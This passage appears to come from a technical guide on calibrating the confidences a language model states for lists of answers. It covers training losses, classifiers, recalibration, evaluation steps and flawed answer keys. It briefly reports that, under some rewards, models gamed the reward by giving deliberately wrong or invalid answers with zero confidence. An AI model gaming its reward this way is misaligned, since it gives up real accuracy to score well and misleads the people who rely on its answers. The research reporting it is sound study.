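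Menon, Rawat and colleagues (2019), in *Multilabel reductions*, prove these results and analyse three other common losses. Only the plain sigmoid loss leads to the labels' own chances. One alternative picks a correct label at random for each training example and treats it as the only one. With the earlier made-up chances for the headache drugs, ideal training would give these outputs:

| Training loss | Acetaminophen | Ibuprofen | Aspirin | Total |
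|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 0.950 | 0.950 | 0.900 | 2.80 |
| Softmax, every correct label counted | 0.339 | 0.339 | 0.321 | 1.00 |
| Softmax, one correct label picked at random | 0.352 | 0.337 | 0.311 | 1.00 |

In the last row, acetaminophen ranks above ibuprofen although both are equally likely to be suitable. This is because acetaminophen was sometimes the only suitable drug, and in those cases the random choice always picked it. Wydmuch, Jasinska and colleagues (2018) note in *A no-regret generalization of hierarchical softmax to extreme multi-label classification* that fastText, a popular text classifier, uses this random choice. They prove that the random choice preserves the labels' order if the labels are independent.

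Engineers can easily use softmax by mistake. According to *Neural Collapse in Multi-label Learning with Pick-all-label Loss* (2023), the cross-entropy function in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, counts every correct label under softmax by default. A model can still rank the labels within each question perfectly, so testing whether the top labels are correct may not reveal the problem. Menon and colleagues warn that these scores aren't calibrated across examples, because each example has its own divisor. As a partial remedy, they suggest training sigmoid outputs through a softmax-style loss that divides them by their sum. But halving all the sigmoids would leave those ratios unchanged, so training still can't determine the total.

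Sigmoid outputs don't help if the training data record only one correct label per example. Menon and colleagues describe a search engine that records only the first document a user clicks, although several may be relevant. If sigmoid outputs are trained on this data with every other document counted as wrong, they learn the chance that each document is the *recorded* one. Exactly one document is recorded each time, so these chances again sum to one.

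These results describe ideal training with plenty of data. Menon and colleagues' experiment used synthetic data and measured how many relevant labels the classifiers ranked near the top. It did not measure whether the probabilities were calibrated.

### A separate confidence classifier

Open questions have no fixed set of labels, but an engineer can train a classifier with a single sigmoid output that reads a question and one answer and estimates the probability that the answer is correct. Damani and colleagues trained such classifiers to compare with RLCR. They took questions and solutions from the model trained on correctness alone, graded the answers, and trained a second copy of Qwen2.5-7B to predict the grades. They trained one version with binary cross-entropy loss and another with the Brier score. They also trained a linear probe on the first model's activations.

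| Source of the confidence | HotpotQA, ECE | HotpotQA, AUROC | Six other datasets, ECE | Six other datasets, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, after training on correctness alone | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Classifier, cross-entropy | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Classifier, Brier score | 0.09 | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Linear probe | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Stated, after RLCR | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

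On HotpotQA, the classifiers nearly matched RLCR without any change to the model that wrote the answers. On unfamiliar datasets, they did worse, especially at ranking. After training on math, both classifiers had the same ECE as RLCR on math problems (0.10) and a higher AUROC (0.78 versus 0.67).

The main drawback is having to run two large models. A smaller classifier needs less compute and may still work if it receives more than the solution. Damani and colleagues trained classifiers with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and those that also received the RLCR model's written analysis of its uncertainty were better calibrated than those that received only the solution. At seven billion parameters, the analysis made little difference.

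In all these tests, each reply contained one answer. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) tested a probe on QAMPARI, a set of questions with many correct answers. The probe estimated whether each of Llama-3-8B's answers was correct, and its ECE was 0.112, compared with 0.532 for the confidences the untrained model stated.

To use a classifier on a list of answers, an evaluator should run it once per answer and hide the other answers and the stated confidences from it. A classifier that sees the whole list might learn to treat the answers as mutually exclusive.

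### Recalibrating the stated numbers

Recalibration takes less work because it converts each stated number into a better one without changing the model, but the method has to treat each answer separately. Temperature scaling, a common way to correct a classifier, divides every raw score by the same constant before applying softmax. With the scores 2, 1 and 0 from the first section, dividing by 2 changes the shares from 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 to about 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. The leading answer looks less certain, but the total is still one because softmax divides by the sum at the end. No adjustment of the scores before that division can change the total.

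A lookup table is a simple method that can change the total. The evaluator marks a few hundred answers, groups them by stated confidence, and replaces each confidence with the accuracy of its group. If answers stated at about 0.33 were correct 90% of the time, the total for a list of three such answers would rise from 1.00 to 2.70. If they were correct 9% of the time, the total would fall to 0.27. Single-label and multi-label questions need separate tables because the same stated confidence may need to be raised for one type and lowered for the other. With 100 answers in a group, an accuracy of 90% has a standard error of 3 percentage points.

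Even a separate table can't recover information that the model has left out of its numbers. Suppose a model states 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 on every HotPotQA question, whether or not the necessary paragraphs are present, and half the questions have them:

| | First answer | Second answer | Third answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real chance, paragraphs present | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.60 |
| Real chance, paragraphs missing | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
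| Recalibrated confidence, every question | 0.215 | 0.065 | 0.045 | 0.325 |

The recalibrated confidences are right on average, and their ECE would be zero, but they are much too low on half the questions and much too high on the rest. A classifier that reads the question could learn to distinguish the two kinds of question.

### Changing the model's training

Puri and colleagues' Brier reward scored each listed answer separately, but the confidences still seem to have tended towards a sum of one on HotPotQA-Modified. Bani-Harouni and colleagues had more success with a different reward and procedure. They prompt Llama-3-8B to list every answer it knows, with a confidence from 0 to 10 after each. The model writes the answers first, and training then treats them as fixed and rewards only the confidences. Each confidence is divided by ten, kept slightly away from 0 and 1, and rewarded with the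 logarithmic score.

| QAMPARI | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.5% | 0.532 | 0.605 |
| After training | 24.8% | 0.082 | 0.695 |

Another table in the same paper gives an ECE of 0.106 and an AUROC of 0.727 for what appears to be the same setting. The improvement is large with either set of figures. Training the model on one answer at a time also helped when it later had to list several, where its ECE was 0.178.

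Bani-Harouni and colleagues don't report the totals, but we can roughly estimate them from the averages. The model wrote about 3.4 answers per question. If nearly all of its error before training was overconfidence, its average confidence was about 0.79 and its average total about 2.7, so the untrained model doesn't seem to have tended to make these lists sum to one. After training, the ECE of 0.082 puts the average total between about 0.6 and 1.1, close to the 0.84 correct answers in an average list. So a per-answer reward can change the total a lot. But because 0.84 is so close to one, we can't tell from the scores whether the trained model adjusts its total to each question or makes every list sum to about one.

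The logarithmic reward is safe here because the answers are fixed, so the model can't gain by giving deliberately wrong ones. Damani and colleagues saw a model do this when they applied a Brier reward to whole replies without also rewarding correctness, and accuracy fell to zero. When they trained only the analysis and the confidence, accuracy stayed at 62.0% and the ECE was 0.08.

Combining a logarithmic penalty with a reward for correctness has less predictable results. On a toy task of guessing the next draw from five options, the model learned to give an invalid answer with zero confidence almost every time. On HotpotQA, it didn't do this and got 59.5% of the answers right.

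**Training with a residual option** would suit single-label questions, because the model could keep its total at one without overstating its confidence in the listed answers. The reward should also include a Brier penalty for the residual option, whose outcome is 1 when every listed answer is wrong. Without that penalty, training would do less to stop the model from giving the option too little confidence. Wang, Ma and Liu's reward scored only the confidence in the final answer, and nobody appears to have tested a residual option in Puri and colleagues' three-answer format.

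On a multi-label question, the "none of these" option needs its own probability rather than one minus the sum of the others. The confidences for the three headache drugs sum to 2.80, yet the chance that none is suitable is 0.02.

Before reinforcement learning, the model could learn to copy **starting examples with varied totals**. The confidences in these examples could come from yes-or-no questions or from a classifier. Bani-Harouni and colleagues point out that a model trained to copy such estimates can't be better than the estimates, so the examples would only be a starting point for reinforcement learning to improve on. This remedy is also untested.

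The closest experiment suggests that starting examples can help but may have side effects. Before RLCR training on mathematics, Damani and colleagues gave the model 500 worked examples with analyses of uncertainty written by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. On mathematics, ECE improved from 0.10 to 0.08 and AUROC from 0.67 to 0.78. But accuracy on other subjects fell from 50.9% to 43.8%, partly because the model had begun to replace its answers with arbitrary numbers. Adding a sentence to the prompt telling it not to do this raised accuracy to 49.8%.

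### When the total should be brought back to one

A model that judges answers separately can give high confidences to answers that contradict each other. Damani and colleagues test for this on single-label questions by averaging the confidence for each distinct answer across separate replies, then adding the averages. If two replies say Paris with confidences of 0.70 and 0.80 and a third says Lyon with 0.40, the averages are 0.75 and 0.40. Their total is 1.15, more than the maximum of one when only one city can be correct. On unfamiliar datasets, RLCR's totals were above one, but much closer to it than those of the model trained on correctness alone. The test can't detect confidences that are too low.

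Ma and colleagues also found that asking about each label separately did worse than the first-step baseline on single-label questions. On HateXplain, a hate-speech dataset, it gave an L1 distance of 0.94 and an F1 of 0.47, compared with 0.81 and 0.58 for the baseline. On a dataset of emotions in podcasts, its L1 distance was also higher, at 1.45 compared with 1.37, but F1 was about the same.

If at most one answer can be correct, an evaluator should therefore lower any total above one. Subtracting the same amount from each confidence to bring the total down to one always improves the expected Brier score, provided no confidence drops below zero. The improvement is larger when the list may lack the correct answer, because the true probabilities then sum to less than one. For confidences of 0.75 and 0.40, subtracting 0.075 from each lowers the expected score by at least 0.0056. Dividing by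 the total may work better if the model has inflated all the confidences by the same factor, as DINCO assumes.

An evaluator should leave a total below one unchanged unless the list of answers is complete, for instance because it includes an option covering all other answers. If the list is complete, the evaluator can raise or lower the total to one.

Some multi-label questions contain small groups of answers that exclude one another. Suppose a model has to say which statements about a patient are true, and gives 0.70 to "blood group A", 0.50 to "blood group O" and 0.40 to "has asthma". The two blood groups can't both be right, so their probabilities can't total more than 1, and the evaluator should lower them to 0.60 and 0.40. Asthma is compatible with either blood group and should stay at 0.40, so the three probabilities total 1.40.

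## Testing whether the confidences can be trusted

To test stated confidences, an evaluator needs the model's replies and a reliable way of marking them. The steps are:

1. Write one prompt, choose K, and collect about a hundred lists for each type of question. Save the confidences exactly as the model wrote them.
2. Mark every answer on every list, not just the first.
3. Compare the average stated total with the average number of correct answers per list.
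4. Plot the distribution of totals and look for a spike at one.
5. Repeat with other values of K.
6. Split the results by difficulty and by the number of acceptable answers.
7. Measure calibration for the top answer, for every answer and for the whole list.
8. Check the answer key before acting on the result.

The prompt should stay the same because its wording affects the numbers. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked two models how confident they were in their own answers to 99 trivia questions, then asked again in different words. The confidences changed by 0.04 to 0.08 on average, and 4% to 9% of them crossed a threshold of 0.8.

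### Ten lists worked through

Suppose a model lists three answers to each of ten questions, five of which are hard single-label questions and five multi-label. To keep the arithmetic simple, the model gives its three answers confidences of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 every time.

| Question | Type | First answer (0.50) | Second answer (0.30) | Third answer (0.20) | Number correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
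| 1 | Hard single-label | Correct | Wrong | Wrong | 1 |
| 2, 3, 4 and 5 | Hard single-label | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 0 each |
| 6 | Multi-label | Correct | Correct | Correct | 3 |
| 7 | Multi-label | Correct | Correct | Wrong | 2 |
| 8 | Multi-label | Correct | Wrong | Correct | 2 |
| 9 | Multi-label | Correct | Wrong | Wrong | 1 |
| 10 | Multi-label | Wrong | Correct | Wrong | 1 |

Every stated total is 1.00, and the ten lists contain ten correct answers, so the average stated total and the average number correct per list are both 1.00. An evaluator who compared only these averages would conclude that the model's totals are right.

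The first warning sign is in the distribution of totals, where all ten are exactly 1.00. A model with totals of 0.20 on the hard questions and 1.80 on the multi-label ones would have the same average, but a plot of its totals would show two separate groups.

Real totals vary more, and some will equal one by chance because models tend to give round numbers. If totals are spread evenly from 0.60 to 1.40 in steps of 0.10, one list in nine will total 1.00. The evaluator should compare the number of lists that total 1.00 with the numbers at nearby totals, after allowing for rounding. A spike at 1.00 is not a fault when each question has exactly one correct answer and the list is sure to contain it.

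Testing other values of K, the number of answers requested, is as useful on multi-label questions as on hard single-label ones. If asking for five answers to multi-label questions raises the average number correct from 1.8 to 2.6, the average stated total should also rise by about 0.8.

K = 1 is worth including because a pull towards one would then mean complete certainty in every answer. If the model gives an answer a confidence of 0.85 on its own but 0.50 when it lists two others beside it, the list format is lowering the confidence. The evaluator should compare totals and top answers across values of K. Scores over all answers aren't comparable, because longer lists contain more unlikely answers.

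**Splitting the results** by type of question reveals the errors that cancelled in the averages:

| | Hard single-label | Multi-label | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average stated total | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Average number correct | 0.20 | 1.80 | 1.00 |
| Top answer, confidence minus accuracy | +0.30 | −0.30 | 0 |
| Every answer, confidence minus accuracy | +0.27 | −0.27 | 0 |
| Every answer, ECE | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0 |
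| Every answer, AUROC | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Whole list, confidence minus accuracy | +0.80 | −0.28 | +0.26 |

The model is far too confident on the hard questions and not confident enough on the others. Its ECE over all ten lists is still zero, because five of the ten answers at 0.50 are correct, three of the ten at 0.30, and two of the ten at 0.20.

Wang and colleagues' results for Llama-3.1-70B show the same pattern, though less clearly. The highest stated confidence in a list was 33.9 points above accuracy on questions with one correct answer, but 4.8 points below it on questions with six. Averaged over all four groups of questions, the model looks overconfident by 12.5 points, which doesn't describe any of the groups well.

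The evaluator should group the questions before marking the answers, by the number of acceptable answers in the answer key and by difficulty, measured by another model's accuracy on the same questions.

Five lists per group are enough for an illustration but too few for a real test. The standard error of the average count in the multi-label group is 0.37, so the shortfall of 0.80 is only about twice the typical size of a chance difference. With 100 lists and the same spread, the standard error would be 0.08.

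### What each score misses

AUROC does not change when the confidence in every answer shifts equally, so it can be high even when the confidences are clearly too low. For example, when Meyer and colleagues asked DeepSeek Flash afterwards for the chance that each answer was correct, the AUROC was 0.920, but the average confidence was 0.776 and the accuracy 0.909.

Mixing question types can also lower AUROC. In the example, AUROC is 0.65 overall, lower than in either group, because a wrong first answer to a hard question (confidence 0.50) ranks above a correct second answer to a multi-label question (0.30).

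*CALIBER* (2026) warns that a model can get a low ECE just by stating its average accuracy for every question. The model in the example does this for each position on the list. Its Brier score is a little more informative. The score is 0.207 over all ten lists, and would be 0.133 if the model stated the success rate for each position within each type of question. But the evaluator has to separate the types of question to know that 0.133 was possible.

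ECE also hides the direction of an error. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) reports what happened when researchers deliberately put wrong labels into a classifier's training data:

| Training labels | Average confidence minus accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | +6.6 points | 7.0% |
| 10% random errors | −4.6 points | 6.4% |
| 20% random errors | −12.3 points | 13.1% |
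| 20% errors between easily confused options | −7.2 points | 8.9% |

With 10% random errors, the classifier went from overconfident to underconfident while its ECE improved slightly. The researchers ran each noisy condition only once, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on whether those runs were typical. An evaluator should report average confidence minus accuracy alongside every ECE.

Scores for a whole list depend on how the evaluator combines the confidences. In the table above, the hard single-label lists use the sum, which gives 1.00, and the multi-label lists use the product formula, which gives 1 − 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.72. One of the five hard lists contains a correct answer, and all five multi-label lists do. The same ten lists can therefore get very different scores:

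| Rule for the whole list | ECE for the whole list |
|---|---|
| Sum for single-label, product for multi-label | 0.54 |
| Sum for every list | 0.40 |
| Product for every list | 0.12 |

The best score comes from treating the answers to single-label questions as independent, which they can't be. Evaluators should say which rule they used, and shouldn't use a good score for the whole list to excuse bad scores for the separate answers.

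### When the model uses only a few numbers

Models tend to repeat the same few confidences, which makes the choice of bins matter more. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, a study from Amazon, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé had Qwen3-32B judge whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative. Over the whole dataset, SST-2, the model used only eight values: 0.60, 0.65, 0.70, 0.75, 0.85, 0.90, 0.95 and 0.98. More than half of its confidences were exactly 0.95. On the study's other three datasets, it used 11 or 12.

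With ten bins of equal width, 0.95 and 0.98 share a bin, so overconfidence at one value can cancel underconfidence at the other. The value 0.90 is on a boundary, so its bin depends on how the evaluator's code treats boundaries.

Bins with equal numbers of answers have a different problem, because they can split identical confidences. Suppose a model states 0.95 for 50 answers and 47 of them, or 94%, are correct. In a single bin, the error is 0.01. If the code divides them into five bins of ten, the average error is 0.05 when the three wrong answers fall in different bins and 0.09 when they all fall in the same one. The measured error could therefore depend on the order of the answers in the file.

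A safer method is to give each stated value its own bin and report how many answers each bin contains. Values with few answers still need to be merged with others or tested on more data. For one group of 25 decisions, *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* estimates that chance alone would produce an ECE of 0.20.

When a model states only a few distinct confidence values, a user also has few thresholds for discarding answers. On SST-2, discarding the least confident 23.6% of Qwen3-32B's answers left the rest 97.9% accurate. To reach 98%, a user had to discard 39.7%, because there was no threshold in between.

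The way the points on an accuracy curve are joined can change which method looks best. Merdjanovska and colleagues compared five methods by plotting accuracy against the share of answers discarded and measuring the area under the curve. When they joined the points with straight lines, agreement between four samples scored highest, at 0.808. But those lines pass through thresholds that don't exist. When they used steps instead, agreement between four samples scored lowest, at 0.683.

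Their remedy is to average the possible digits in each place, weighted by the probabilities the model gives them, so a written 95 also reflects the other digits the model might have produced. On SST-2, this raised the number of distinct confidence values from eight to 630, and a user could reach 98% accuracy by discarding 28.1% of the answers. The finer values were hardly better calibrated, with average ECE over the four datasets falling only from 0.235 to 0.234.

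### Answer keys with missing answers

An incomplete answer key can make good confidences look too high. Suppose the key for the headache question lists only ibuprofen. A model that gives the three drugs 0.95, 0.95 and 0.90 has a total of 2.80, which is about right, but it looks far too confident because the marker counts only one correct answer. A model that divides 1.00 among the three drugs appears to have the right total.

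If a key contains each correct answer with chance r, an answer whose true chance of being correct is p matches the key with chance rp. The average count then falls from S to rS. Collecting more questions makes the estimate of rS more precise but doesn't bring it closer to S. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) makes the same point about annotators' errors, and adds that a majority vote doesn't necessarily remove the bias.

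Suppose that, in the ten-list example, the key for each multi-label question keeps only one correct answer, which is always on the model's list. The average count in that group falls from 1.80 to 1.00, which matches the stated total, so the model no longer looks underconfident there. Over all ten lists, the average count falls to 0.60, and the model now looks overconfident.

Researchers in computer vision met this problem with ImageNet, a collection of photographs that each have one label from a set of 1,000. A photograph of a desk might show a monitor, a keyboard and a mouse, but only one of them counts as correct. Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, relabelled the 50,000 images used for testing. They collected candidate labels from several models and had five people judge each candidate wherever the models and the original label didn't all agree. They dropped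 images that had no label left, and ended up with 57,553 labels for 46,837 images. About 29% of the images they re-annotated had more than one valid label.

Models had also learned which correct answer the key was likely to contain. For images labelled "desktop computer", a model choosing at random among the valid labels would match the original label about 30% of the time. Two leading models matched it 71% of the time. High accuracy on a key with one answer per question can therefore come partly from predicting which correct answer the key contains.

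Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled the same images again and found that 33.3% had several valid labels and about 12% of the original labels were wrong. Scoring against the new labels raised accuracy by up to 1.2% for models trained on labelled images, but by 5% to 6% for language models that accept images. The language models probably gained more because they hadn't learned the patterns in the old labels.

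Question sets for language models have the same gaps. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets*, checked more than 1,000 questions from 16 datasets whose answers come from databases of facts. In the average dataset, only 57% of the answers they checked were correct. One question asks for an American actress known for a film "where she also starred as an actor". The answer key lists only Lindsay Lohan, though Barbra Streisand and Angelina Jolie also fit.

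Gaps in an answer key can survive careful checking. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025), which presents a set of hard web-search questions, removed 13 that had ambiguous answers or more than one valid answer. *FineVerify* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) then found 10 errors in a sample of 200 questions from the published set. One question asks for a player's previous team, and the key lists one team although three are correct. *FineVerify* found such cases by having a model answer repeatedly, checking each answer against every requirement in the question, and reviewing questions where several answers passed.

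Meyer and colleagues show how much the key can affect a test of confidence. They checked by hand every answer that their automatic marker had called wrong:

| | DeepSeek Flash | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Marked wrong, out of 100 | 14 | 12 |
| Actually correct | 4 | 3 |
| Dropped because the question was disputed | 1 | 1 |
| Still wrong | 9 | 8 |
| Accuracy before and after | 0.86, 0.909 | 0.88, 0.919 |

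Some of the correct answers were other forms of a name, such as "Hazell" for "James Hazell". In another case, the answer key was wrong about how many Grand Slam titles Jimmy Connors had won. Single-label questions, including those in HotPotQA, are therefore at risk too. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) gives an example where the key lists "Salma Hayek Pinault" but should also accept "Salma Hayek".

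Checking only the answers marked wrong can only raise the measured accuracy, so an evaluator should also check some of those marked correct, without showing the checker the confidences. A random sample is enough to adjust the average number of correct answers per list. Suppose 100 lists of three contain 100 answers marked correct and 200 marked wrong. If a person checks 50 of those marked wrong and finds that 10 are right, about 40 of the 200 are probably right. If the answers marked correct are all right, the average rises from 1.00 to 1.40.

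This test doesn't require a complete key, one that lists every acceptable answer, because someone can count the correct answers on a list by judging only the K answers the model gave. A complete key does help when the evaluator wants to split questions by the number of acceptable answers.

Wang and colleagues chose subjects whose answers people can list in full and avoided questions such as "Tell me a great scientist in 2025." Evaluators who write their own answer keys should ask annotators to select every acceptable option. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studied models that rate other models' output. Rating models chosen for their agreement with people who could pick only one option performed as much as 34% worse than those chosen by methods that allow for several reasonable ratings.

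An evaluator should correct the answer key before recalibrating. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* notes that wrong labels lower the measured accuracy, so recalibration sets the confidences too low. If the key keeps only one of the correct answers to each multi-label question, recalibration could lower a well-calibrated total confidence of 2.80 to about one.

### From symptom to next step

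| Symptom | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Totals spike at one for every K and every type of question | A pull towards one, or a prompt that requires it | Check the prompt, then ask about each answer separately |
| Totals vary but are too high in every group | General overconfidence | Recalibrate on marked answers |
| The average total matches the average count, but the groups don't | Opposite errors that cancel | Report and correct each group separately |
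| The total is right, but the top answer's confidence is too low | Confidence spread too evenly over the list | Recalibrate each position on the list |
| AUROC is high, but average confidence differs from accuracy | A similar shift in every confidence | Replace each stated value with its measured accuracy |
| ECE changes a lot with the bins | Few distinct values, or too few answers | Use one bin per value and collect more answers |
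| The whole-list score is much better than the answer scores | The wrong rule for combining confidences | Check whether the answers exclude one another |
| Many confident answers are marked wrong | Overconfidence, or gaps in the answer key | Have a person check a sample without seeing the confidences |
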